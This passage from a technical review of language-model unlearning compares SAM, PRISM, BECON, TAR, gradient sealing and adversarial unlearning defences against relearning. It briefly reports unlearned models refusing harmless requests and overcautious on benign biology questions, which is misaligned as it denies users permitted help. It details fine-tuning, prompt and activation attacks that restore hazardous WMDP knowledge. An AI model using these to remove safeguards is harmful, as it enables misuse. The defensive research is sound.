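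| Method | Relearning steps | Recitation | Forget-set questions | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain loss | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.3 |
| | 50 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| | 100 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 57.4 |
| NPO with SAM | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| | 50 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| | 100 | 15.6 | 35.4 | 60.7 |
| PRISM | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.6 |
| | 50 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 46.6 |
| | 100 | 6.8 | 33.0 | 63.2 |

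After 50 steps, the SAM model's score on the retain set had fallen from 32.8 to 8.7. Its score of zero on forget-set questions at that point is weak evidence of lasting forgetting, because it could hardly answer related questions either. After 100 steps, its retain-set score had risen to 60.7, almost twice its score before the attack, and it could answer questions about the books again. This temporary drop wouldn't protect the forgotten material from an attacker who kept training.

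The collapse also happens without SAM. When Yan and colleagues limited the attacker to 100 samples, the retain-set score fell to 18.4 after 50 steps with SAM, and to 6.0 for NPO with a retain loss. Both models recovered to about 60 after 100 steps. With or without SAM, NPO may leave a model in a fragile state that the first steps of further training make worse.

RMU was much worse at preventing the model from relearning the text. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on the same 100 samples, its recitation score rose from 0.4 to 91.9 and its forget-set question score from 10.9 to 47.8. Yan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily overwrites the random disturbance that RMU adds to the activations.

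Even when SAM flattens the forget loss, unlearning can damage the model if it isn't stopped in time. In the same study, the retain-set score under NPO with SAM fell almost to zero when unlearning went on too long, much as it did under gradient ascent. *MUSE* had found a similar drop with NPO alone on news articles.

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* reports a more favourable result on this trade-off. It finds that SAM outperforms stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training method, and relies less on the retain set to preserve the model's performance. SAM normally reduces how much noise a model memorises from its training data, but the paper shows that SAM loses this property when fitting the forget set.

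### Smoothing the activations as well

PRISM is meant to keep SAM's resistance to relearning without the collapse. It smooths both the model's weights and its internal activations, which Yan and colleagues call dual-space smoothness.

They first train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations at one layer and distinguishes forget-set material from harmless text. They train it on both the original activations and copies with a small disturbance chosen to mislead it, so that slight changes in the activations are less likely to fool it.

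They then freeze the probe and train the model to unlearn the forget set. The forget loss is the NPO loss plus a penalty that falls as the probe becomes more confident that forget-set text is harmless. The penalty pushes the activations away from the boundary between the two classes, so that a jailbreak has to move them further to recover the original behaviour. SAM flattens the combined loss with respect to the weights.

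The last part limits damage to the retain set. Let g_f be the gradient of the smoothed forget loss and g_r the gradient of the retain loss. PRISM replaces g_f with

g_f − (g_f · g_r/‖g_r‖²) · g_r

PRISM subtracts the part of the forgetting step g_f that lies along the retain gradient g_r. For example, if g_f = (3, 4) and g_r = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A very small step in that direction leaves the retain loss almost unchanged, though a larger one can still raise it. PRISM then adds the retain gradient to keep improving the model on the retain set.

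Yan and colleagues removed the parts in turn to see what each one did:

| Version | Retain-set questions after 50 steps | Recitation after 100 steps | Forget-set questions after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 46.6 | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| Without the probe | 24.4 | 11.1 | 41.0 |
| Without SAM | 13.5 | 16.7 | 32.3 |
| Without the gradient correction | 1.3 | 15.7 | 29.1 |

The gradient correction did the most to prevent the collapse. The version without SAM also collapsed, which is further evidence that flattening did not cause the collapse. SAM's clearest benefit was reducing recitation, since the recitation score more than doubled without it.

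But SAM didn't stop the model from relearning the facts. The full method scored 33.0 on forget-set questions after 100 steps, slightly worse than the version without SAM. Task Vector, which had hardly any unlearning effect in this study, scored 34.3. PRISM was much better at stopping the model from reciting the books than at stopping it from answering questions about them. That may be useful to a copyright holder, but it is less useful for withholding knowledge, because an attacker doesn't need the original wording.

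PRISM takes about as long per step as NPO with SAM, 11.2 seconds compared with 11.1. It also did slightly better against prompts, giving harmful responses 29% of the time when the first 15 words or word fragments were supplied, compared with 33% for NPO with SAM. But both models refused every prompt in a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, while the original model refused 88%. Some of the protection may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind.

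Flatness didn't protect privacy either. Yan and colleagues combined forgetting, privacy and retain-set performance into one score, and on news articles NPO with SAM scored zero because it leaked membership information more than the other methods they compared. The zero overstates the failure, because their formula gives zero to whichever method leaks most, however small the differences are. The result is still unsurprising, because SAM limits how quickly the forget loss changes as the weights change, but removed text can stand out in the model's answers even if nobody changes the weights.

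### Plateaus and uneven curvature

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argued in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a defence should also shape the loss surface the attacker descends, making it a plateau with a small gradient and very uneven curvature. Their method, BECON, can be added to NPO.

To create a plateau, they work out how much one step of length ρ would lower the ordinary loss on the forget set, then train the model to make that improvement small. By the same approximation as before, the improvement is

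ρ × size of the attacker's gradient

BECON applies SAM's penalty to the ordinary training loss instead of the NPO loss. This addresses the mismatch in NPO with SAM, where the penalised gradient can shrink while the attacker's gradient stays large. BECON also gives more weight to the examples whose loss would change most.

Uneven curvature slows gradient descent by limiting the size of its steps. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is then 100. A learning rate above 2/100 makes each step in the steep direction overshoot further than the last. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step reaches the bottom in the steep direction but covers only 1% of the distance in the shallow one. Halving the remaining distance in the shallow direction takes 69 steps. With κ = 10,000 and the same steep curvature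 and learning rate, it takes about 6,900.

Uneven curvature isn't enough on its own, because the attacker may not need the shallow direction. If moving in the steep direction recovers most of the knowledge, a single step could be enough. Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a lower limit on how much relearning remains after t steps. Let the gap be the difference between the current loss on the forget set and the lowest possible loss. For κ above 2 and a learning rate that isn't extremely small, the limit has the form

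remaining gap ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3t) · initial gap − weighted sum of squared gradients

A large κ makes the first term shrink slowly, and small gradients keep the amount subtracted low. The defence needs both.

The argument is for combining flatness with uneven curvature, because a small gradient alone might mean that the model has almost relearned the material already. Under the theorem's assumptions, the gap between the current loss and its minimum is at most the squared size of the gradient divided by twice the smallest curvature. If the gradient has size 0.1 and the smallest curvature is 1, the gap can't exceed 0.005, so little remains to relearn. If the smallest curvature is 0.001, the gap can be as large as 5. A plateau can therefore lie far above the minimum only if the surface curves very gently in some direction.

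The theorem is only a rough guide to language models. It assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is generally untrue of neural networks. It also assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. Attackers are more likely to use an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales its steps, so small gradients need not produce small steps.

Calculating the exact curvature of a large model is also impractical, so BECON uses gradients as a proxy. It divides each batch of examples into groups, computes a gradient for each group, and trains the model to make the smallest gradient smaller and the largest one larger. In the unlearning experiment, each batch had four examples in two groups, so BECON used only two gradients to represent the extremes of curvature in a model with seven billion weights.

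Even so, BECON's result was better than the one reported for SAM. On Zephyr-7B and the WMDP biology questions, NPO with BECON scored 0.64 after relearning on 60 samples, compared with 0.37 for NPO alone. Assuming again that the original model scored 0.36, the attack undid about 26% of the forgetting, compared with 76% for NPO with SAM. After three passes through the relearning data, the score for NPO alone had fallen from 0.74 to 0.49, while the score with BECON remained at 0.74.

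Nguyen and colleagues didn't test NPO with SAM, so the comparison between the two defences is indirect. Their scores for plain NPO match Fan and colleagues' scores before relearning and after 60 samples, which suggests that the tests were similar. But Nguyen and colleagues don't report the unlearned model's general ability. A damaged model that answers at random would also score about 0.75, so readers need that measure to judge how much of the result is lasting forgetting.

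They tried much longer attacks in a related experiment on stopping fine-tuning from making Llama-2-7B comply with harmful requests. They compared BECON with Booster, which uses a very similar plateau penalty without the curvature terms, and with tampering attack resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after the attack.

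| Passes through the attacker's data | TAR | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 24.3% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 51.9% | 52.5% |

BECON and Booster resisted the attacks much longer than TAR, but after 100 passes all three models gave harmful responses more than half the time. The curvature terms seem to have added little here, since Booster did slightly better than BECON in all but the shortest attack. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

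BECON took 5.7 hours to train and needed 60 gigabytes of memory, while TAR took 2.7 hours and needed 78 gigabytes. BECON also lowered accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning from 59.0% to 55.3%. These figures come from the experiment on harmful requests, so they don't establish which method would better protect an unlearned model.

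## Does training against simulated fine-tuning keep forgotten knowledge out?

Training against simulated fine-tuning can keep forgotten knowledge out for several hundred fine-tuning steps if the attack resembles the simulation, but the protection isn't permanent. When other researchers re-tested the best-known defence of this kind, they sometimes broke it just by repeating the same attack with a different random seed.

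*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents this defence, called tampering attack resistance (TAR), for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer repeatedly attacks their own model during training, and each time adjusts the starting weights so that the next attack works less well. SAM is a related method that takes less compute, because it prepares a model for one short shift of its weights instead of a whole fine-tuning run.

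### Two nested loops

TAR first applies a safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use Random Mapping, which resembles RMU. It assigns a fixed random direction to each token (a word or word fragment) and trains the model to turn its activations on forget-set text towards those directions. Ordinary training on the retain set limits the damage to the model's other abilities. Random Mapping hides the knowledge from someone who only asks the model questions, but fine-tuning soon brings it back.

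The developer then runs two nested loops. The inner loop copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on forget-set material, as an attacker would. The outer loop measures how much forgotten knowledge the copy has recovered and changes the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The experiments on hazardous knowledge used 750 outer steps.

Let w be the original weights, and A(w) the weights after a simulated attack A. TAR minimises

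s · average over attacks of T(A(w)) + retain loss(w)

T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model still does badly on the forget set. The setting s controls the weight given to tamper resistance relative to general ability. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set plus a penalty for changing the model's activations on that set.

To improve w by gradient descent, the developer needs to know how a small change in w would affect the model 64 steps later. An exact answer would require differentiating through every step of the attack, which is impractical with billions of weights. TAR instead writes the attacked weights as

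A(w) = w + d

and treats the shift d as fixed. Any change to w then changes A(w) by the same amount. The developer can therefore compute the gradient of T at the attacked weights and use it directly to update the original ones.

The shortcut ignores the fact that fine-tuning can erase changes to its starting point. Suppose the attacker's loss has curvature c in some direction, and the attacker uses gradient descent with learning rate η. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the share of a change to w that survives the attack is

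(1 − ηc)^64

If ηc is 0.001, about 94% of the change survives. If ηc is 0.1, only about 0.1% survives, but TAR still assumes that all of it does. Some of TAR's training may therefore go into changes that an attacker would quickly undo.

Simulating attacks also takes a lot of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues get several attacks from each run. The copy of the model after four steps counts as one attack, the copy after eight steps as another, and so on. Even so, they used eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to train a model with eight billion weights.

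### Why the defence maximises entropy

An obvious choice for T is the attacker's loss with its sign reversed. Attackers usually minimise cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct next token probability p. But a model can have a high cross-entropy because it is confidently wrong. Suppose there are four tokens, and the model gives the correct one 1%, a wrong one 97% and the other two 1% each. Its cross-entropy is 4.6, compared with 1.4 for a model that gives every token 25%.

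When Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR to raise the attacker's cross-entropy loss, the model learned to block only the start of the attack. This loss rose sharply in the first few steps but was low in later ones, so an attacker who kept fine-tuning would have recovered the knowledge.

They therefore chose to maximise entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities:

entropy = −(sum of p · ln p over all tokens)

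In the example, the confidently wrong model has an entropy of only 0.17, while the model that gives every token 25% has the maximum, 1.4. With entropy as the goal, the defence eventually held at every step of the simulated attack. The attacker's loss stayed flat at a high value, whereas using cross-entropy had only raised the loss at the start of the attack.

The resistance lasted well beyond the 64 simulated steps. In one test, the attacker's loss stayed high for all 1,000 steps against TAR. Against LLMU, an older unlearning method, it took fewer than 20 steps to fall to the level at which knowledge returns. Longer simulations during training made the resistance last longer, so a developer can get more protection by using more computation.

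### The 2024 results on Llama-3

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B, an open model Meta released in 2024. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity version and 24 on each of the other versions, with 500 steps per attack. The table gives their revised results. General accuracy is the score on a broad knowledge test, and random guessing would score 25% in every column.

| Subject | Defence | General accuracy | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
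|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

In biosecurity, the average attack undid about 86% of RMU's forgetting but only 17% of TAR's. However, TAR also reduced general accuracy much more than RMU did, by 12.6 points, or about 30% of the original model's lead over guessing.

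A developer could set s to 1 instead of 4, which makes the model slightly less resistant to attack but sacrifices much less general accuracy. At that setting, general accuracy was 62.5%, and the average biosecurity score after attack was 39.9%.

The stages of TAR have different effects. The initial safeguard alone lowered the biosecurity score to 27.3%, but attacks raised it to 61.6%. With only the two loops, the score was 47.3% before any attack and 35.5% afterwards. Fine-tuning on biology text had made the model worse at biology, which suggests that TAR works partly by making an attack damage the model.

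Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when TAR kept the hazardous score low, the attacked model's general accuracy was low too. This doesn't hurt the defender, but it could harm an honest user whose data happens to include some forget-set material. Fine-tuning on unrelated material worked normally. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose by only two points.

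TAR was less successful at making a model keep refusing harmful requests. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary Llama-3 model. Before fine-tuning, they worked more often against the TAR model (31.4%) than against the ordinary one (14.7%).

### How an average can hide a successful attack

An attacker needs only one attack to work. TAR's average of 35.2% in biosecurity could in principle come from 25 attacks that scored 33.8% and one that scored 70.5%, recovering all the forgotten knowledge. The average also depends on which attacks the researchers include, since each weak one lowers it.

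Something similar happened while Tamirisa and colleagues were developing TAR. An earlier version averaged 44.9% over the 26 attacks, but 58.7% over two attacks that combined forget-set and retain-set data. After the researchers added a shorter attack of this kind to the simulation, the averages fell to 35.2% over all 26 attacks and 29.7% over those two. A developer can therefore fix a weakness of this kind, but only if they find it before releasing the weights.

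The final version of TAR was still less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and against some learning rates not used in its training. The biosecurity simulation had covered only six attacks, made from three kinds of data and two learning rates, and all of them updated every weight. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that adding more kinds of attack would fix these gaps, but each addition increases the compute needed for training.

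### What changed when others re-tested TAR

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested the released biosecurity model. It repeated three of the original attacks five times each with the original code, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training data. The first version of the TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third scored about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, not far below the undefended model.

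The originally reported scores all fell within the range of the five runs, so they were genuine but lucky. An attacker can easily repeat a run, and if each run has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%.

Tamirisa and colleagues later traced the problem to a software bug that stopped their chosen random seeds from taking effect, so their tests reused data orders from training. After fixing it, they found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied between runs at 1,000 steps, the length of the attacks in the re-test. They had first claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but the revised paper claims only hundreds. Their corrected results are therefore compatible with the re-test, but an attacker who can run 500 steps can probably run 1,000.

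Qi and colleagues also found that small changes to the fine-tuning setup helped attacks succeed. Attacks were more reliable with a standard fine-tuning program than with the original researchers' own. Changing how the learning rate varied over the run made an unreliable attack succeed consistently. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning largely broke the defence, as the original paper had already reported.

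Much of TAR's effect has been traced to the first few steps of fine-tuning, when very large gradients can cause updates that wreck the model. An attack that stays stable through this phase avoids most of the damage. Much of the protection still seems to depend on these early steps, even though maximising entropy was meant to protect the model throughout fine-tuning.

The knowledge was also still in the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it only on retain-set biology text, which TAR isn't supposed to suppress, and most of its hazardous-biology score came back. This text is harmless, so it can't have taught the model the missing answers. They therefore warn against calling such methods unlearning. They also distinguish this sense of "unlearning" from removing one person's record, which their experiments didn't test.

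The choice of metric had hidden some of this. The standard WMDP test compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its first token. The first released version of TAR scored close to chance on that test. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues blamed this weakness on hazardous material that had slipped into their retain set. A second version trained on cleaned data no longer had the weakness but was overcautious about harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR did worse on a wider range of ordinary tasks and answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

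Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates against protected models, including TAR models, from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Sealing a subject before the model learns it

An attacker might also use fine-tuning to teach a model something it never knew. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make a subject hard to learn by shrinking the gradients that fine-tuning on it would produce.

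Their method uses the gates inside each layer of a language model. A gate turns an input u into

u / (1 + e^(−u))

which is close to u for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. The gradient that reaches a gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this curve. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, but its size is only about 0.05 at u = −4 and 0.001 at u = −9. If text on the forbidden subject drives a gate's input far below zero, fine-tuning on that text can hardly change the gate.

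The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject, and notes which gates' inputs rise most. They then discard the copy, return to the original model and minimise

forget loss + λ₁ · average of max(0, u − τ)² + λ₂ · retain loss

The average covers the selected gates on forbidden text, and τ is a negative threshold. With τ = −4, an input of −1 adds a penalty of 9, and inputs below −4 add nothing. The method needs only one trial run to choose the gates, so it avoids TAR's repeated simulations.

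In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues selected the 10% of channels in each layer that had changed most in a trial run, then blocked all updates to them during a real one. The model still learned about three quarters as much as it did without the block. Much of the learning shifted to the other weights, perhaps partly because the researchers kept the overall size of each update the same.

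For the main test, the researchers used models that had never seen 20 of the invented authors in TOFU. The defender had half of the questions about each author, and the attacker fine-tuned on the other half. The table shows extraction strength after five passes through the attacker's data. This is the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts without a mistake when given the preceding words. Lower scores are better, but the attack's settings varied between models, so the rows aren't comparable. In the last column, the defender had the attacker's exact data.

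| Model | No defence | NPO with SAM | Gradient sealing | Gradient sealing, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 16.3% | 13.7% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 19.4% | 21.4% | 19.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 19.6% | 21.3% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen, 2 billion | 6.7% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 26.4% | 22.8% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 90.9% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 45.1% |

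When the defender and attacker had different questions, sealing helped a little on four models and not at all on the other two. Li and colleagues emphasise that their method came first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons, but the ranking only compares defences with one another, so a method can rank highly without improving on an undefended model. Sealing worked much better when the defender had the attacker's exact data, which a real developer could rarely count on.

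They also tried sealing on Zephyr-7B, which already had the hazardous knowledge. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, the biology score was 34.1% with sealing, 34.8% with RMU and 65.4% without a defence. The difference between sealing and RMU is about nine questions out of 1,273, from a single run of each. RMU averaged 64.9% after the attacks on Llama-3, so this attack was probably much milder, although the models also differ. The comparison didn't include TAR.

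Fine-tuning also undid much of the sealing. On the two-billion-weight Qwen model, sealing had reduced the average slope of the selected gates from 0.40 to 0.31, and ten passes of fine-tuning raised it back to 0.37. The extraction score rose from 3.4% to 5.4% with sealing and from 6.0% to 6.9% without it. The sealed model's score was still lower at the end, but mainly because it had started lower.

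Sealing didn't prevent useful fine-tuning. After two passes through economics material, three sealed models predicted new economics text almost as well as unsealed ones. When the researchers then attacked the two-billion-weight models, the sealed one scored 5.1% and the unsealed one 6.5%.

### The value of raising an attacker's costs

Defenders of this research reply that a safeguard can be useful without being permanent. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around TAR, but say it raises their initial costs. They exclude attackers who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards. On this view, a defence succeeds once fine-tuning costs as much as the attacker's next-best option.

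Qi and colleagues agree that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases, and could help to stop ordinary users from removing a safeguard by accident, but they object to broad claims of durability. They point to the ratings for household safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know from such a rating what the test covered, and don't expect the safe to hold forever. A similar rating for TAR might certify that it withstands 500 steps of specified kinds of fine-tuning.

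The comparison with safes is limited because a burglar has to open every safe separately, whereas one person who breaks an open model's safeguard can publish the altered weights, so nobody else has to repeat the work. Making safeguards harder to break therefore helps most when few people have both the means and the motive to attack, or when a delay gives others time to prepare.

Developers may be able to make relearning harder still if they act before the model has learned the material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data and also ran gradient ascent on such text at intervals throughout the original training. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. The test used medicine only as a stand-in for hazardous subjects, and its result isn't a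 guarantee, since *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that removing information can't by itself ensure slow relearning.

A company that keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning as a service can take a simpler approach and reapply the weight changes from unlearning after a customer has finished fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents an unlearning method that doesn't resist full fine-tuning, but in tests on WMDP, reapplying its weight changes preserved the unlearning effect. This approach also avoids the damage to other abilities that the paper considers typical of defences against fine-tuning. It doesn't work once the weights are public, because an attacker has no reason to reapply the changes.

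## Does adversarial training inside the model stop prompts from recovering knowledge?

Adversarial training inside the model can make prompts less effective at recovering forgotten knowledge, but it doesn't stop them. During unlearning, the developer disturbs the model's activations in the way most likely to bring back a forgotten answer, then trains the model not to give it. In the main test, this lowered recall of forgotten facts from 40.3 to 15.5 on a scale of 100, but the model also lost more of the related facts it should have kept. A later test found that the method added no protection against prompts. It also doesn't reliably hide which texts the model was trained on.

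### Why a rephrased question can work

Unlearning trains a model on particular texts or questions, and the effect carries over to other wordings only as far as the model processes them similarly. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that such training adds shallow mechanisms that suppress certain answers in certain contexts. A question that doesn't trigger the suppression can then still get the old answer.

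Jin and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3-8B to reply that it didn't know the answer when asked about a person in RWKU, their benchmark about famous people. Its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, apparently because the model had learned to refuse questions and these sentences weren't phrased as questions.

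Methods that don't train refusals have a similar weakness. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found that altering the WMDP biology questions recovered more knowledge from models unlearned with RMU and NPO. At one level of alteration, the RMU model scored only 2.2 points below the original model, although the changes may also have made the questions harder for the original model. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that standard tests miss such failures because they use plain questions.

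The surrounding conversation can also bring back forgotten knowledge. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports that a single exchange in which the user reintroduced forgotten material fully undid unlearning by SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. The test is demanding because the user already knew part of what the model was supposed to forget.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes more direct evidence that the knowledge remains. When researchers altered an unlearned model's activations without changing its weights, its biology score rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

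Yuan and colleagues found that optimised prompts recovered forgotten knowledge for 55.2% of questions, even when the attacker had no access to the unlearned model. The prompts raised recovery by at most about 15 percentage points over the unaltered questions, so the model could probably answer many of these questions without an attack.

### Finding the worst disturbance and training against it

A developer could search for prompts that recover the knowledge and train the model to resist each one. But this search is slow, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way numbers can. It also can't cover every prompt, because there are far more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. In tests by Yan and colleagues, flattening the loss surface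 with SAM gave little protection against prompts.

Latent adversarial unlearning, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, searches among the model's activations instead of among prompts. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a layer, which was layer 4 in the main tests.
2. The model processes a forget-set question up to that layer, and the developer adds a disturbance δ to the activations there.
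3. With the weights fixed, the developer adjusts δ in several steps to make the forgotten answer as probable as possible. The length of δ may not exceed a limit κ. The main tests used six steps.
4. With δ fixed and still in place, the developer updates the weights to make the answer less probable.
5. The developer repeats the process with a new disturbance for the next batch of questions. After training, the model runs without any disturbance.

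Let p(y | x, δ) be the probability that the model gives the forgotten answer y to the question x under the disturbance δ. The developer chooses the weights to minimise

average over the forget set of [largest log p(y | x, δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ κ] + λ · retain loss

This is a min-max problem, because the developer minimises what an imagined attacker maximises. SAM solves a problem of the same form, but it shifts the weights instead of the activations.

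The expression in brackets is the gradient-ascent loss under the worst disturbance, so this version of the method is called AdvGA. AdvNPO uses the NPO loss instead. Let δ* be the worst disturbance, and let r* be p(y | x, δ*) divided by the probability that the original model gives the answer without any disturbance. In the notation of the original NPO loss, AdvNPO minimises the average of

(2/b) · log(1 + r*^b)

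Yuan and colleagues print a ratio of losses where the original NPO formula has a ratio of probabilities, but the aim is the same.

The disturbance changes when NPO stops training on an answer. Suppose b = 1, and unlearning has made an answer a hundred times less likely than it was. NPO's fading factor is then about 0.02, so training on that answer has almost stopped. If a disturbance can bring the answer back to half its original probability, r* is 0.5 and AdvNPO's factor is about 0.67. AdvNPO therefore keeps training on answers that have become unlikely but that a disturbance can easily restore.

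### How well a disturbance stands in for a prompt

A prompt affects the later layers only through the activations it produces. If a rewording shifts those activations by less than κ, the worst disturbance within that limit recovers the answer at least as well as the rewording does. A model that resists the worst disturbance therefore resists every such rewording, including ones nobody has thought of.

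Suppose a single activation equals the log-odds of the forgotten answer. After ordinary unlearning, the direct question gives −4, a probability of about 2%. A rewording that adds 3 gives −1, or about 27%. The developer then trains against disturbances of up to 3 until the activation is −4 even with 3 added. The direct question now gives −7, and the rewording gives −4, or about 2%. But a prompt that adds 6 still raises the probability to about 27%.

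Searching the activations also takes much less computation than searching for prompts. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a model to refuse harmful requests while its activations were disturbed in this way. Their method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than training against optimised prompts, and did at least as well on all but one measure.

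The substitution can fail even when κ is large. A prompt can add new words, such as true facts about the forgotten person, but a disturbance only changes the activations for words already in the question. Some disturbances also don't match any prompt. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) substantially changed the lists of numbers that represent words at a model's input, and found that the nearest real word to each list was still the original one. Training against such disturbances may weaken some of the model's abilities in order to block attacks that no user could type.

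A strong enough disturbance can also force a model to give an answer it never knew. Che and colleagues guarded against this in their tests by requiring one disturbance to work on every question. AdvNPO fits a new disturbance to each batch, so some of its training may go into resisting forced answers.

There is some evidence that attacks on a model's activations and attacks through prompts exploit the same weaknesses. When Che and colleagues attacked 65 models that had unlearned hazardous biology, both kinds of attack tended to succeed on the same models. The correlations were weaker for the UK AI Security Institute's own undisclosed prompt attacks. A developer can also train against both kinds, as *MixAT* (2025) does with reworded prompts and continuous perturbations.

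### Forgotten facts and neighbouring facts

Yuan and colleagues tested their methods on RWKU, averaging the results over ten people to be forgotten. The benchmark also tests neighbouring facts, which the model should keep even though they are closely related to the person. A model that forgets Stephen King should no longer identify who wrote *The Shining*, but should still identify who played Jack Torrance in the film.

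The table gives recall on a scale of 0 to 100, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. Recall should be low for forgotten facts and high for neighbouring facts. The methods in the last two rows add a retain loss that penalises changes to the model's predictions.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: forgotten | Llama-3-8B: neighbouring | Llama-3.1-8B: forgotten | Llama-3.1-8B: neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
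| None | 76.9 | 87.6 | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 52.4 | 41.4 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 38.3 | 66.7 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 | 18.7 | 58.6 |
| NPO with retain loss | 45.4 | 77.6 | 41.4 | 71.6 |
| AdvNPO with retain loss | 19.5 | 69.4 | 20.7 | 63.0 |

On Llama-3-8B, NPO lowered recall of forgotten facts by 36.6 points and scores on neighbouring facts by 12.5. AdvNPO lowered them by another 24.8 and 11.8 points respectively, so the additional forgetting was less precise. With the retain loss, AdvNPO lowered recall of forgotten facts by a further 25.9 points and scores on neighbouring facts by 8.2. The comparison doesn't show whether longer training with plain NPO could have achieved a similar trade-off.

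According to the paper's abstract, the loss of neighbouring knowledge is below 11.6%, but on Llama-3-8B, AdvNPO without a retain loss scored 15.7% lower than NPO on this knowledge. On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGA scored 41.3% lower than gradient ascent, and its score on a test of general factual knowledge fell from 48.7 to 28.8. AdvNPO had little effect on general reasoning and factual knowledge.

The disturbance helped NPO much more than it helped gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B. This may be because gradient ascent has no fading factor for the disturbance to correct.

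Yuan and colleagues then attacked the models with prompts optimised for the test questions themselves. Recall rose about half as much with AdvNPO as with NPO. If NPO's recall rose by the 15 points reported earlier, AdvNPO's would have risen by seven or eight, to about 23, still well below NPO's level before any attack. AdvNPO resisted best when the attacker had no access to the unlearned model and optimised the prompts on the original one.

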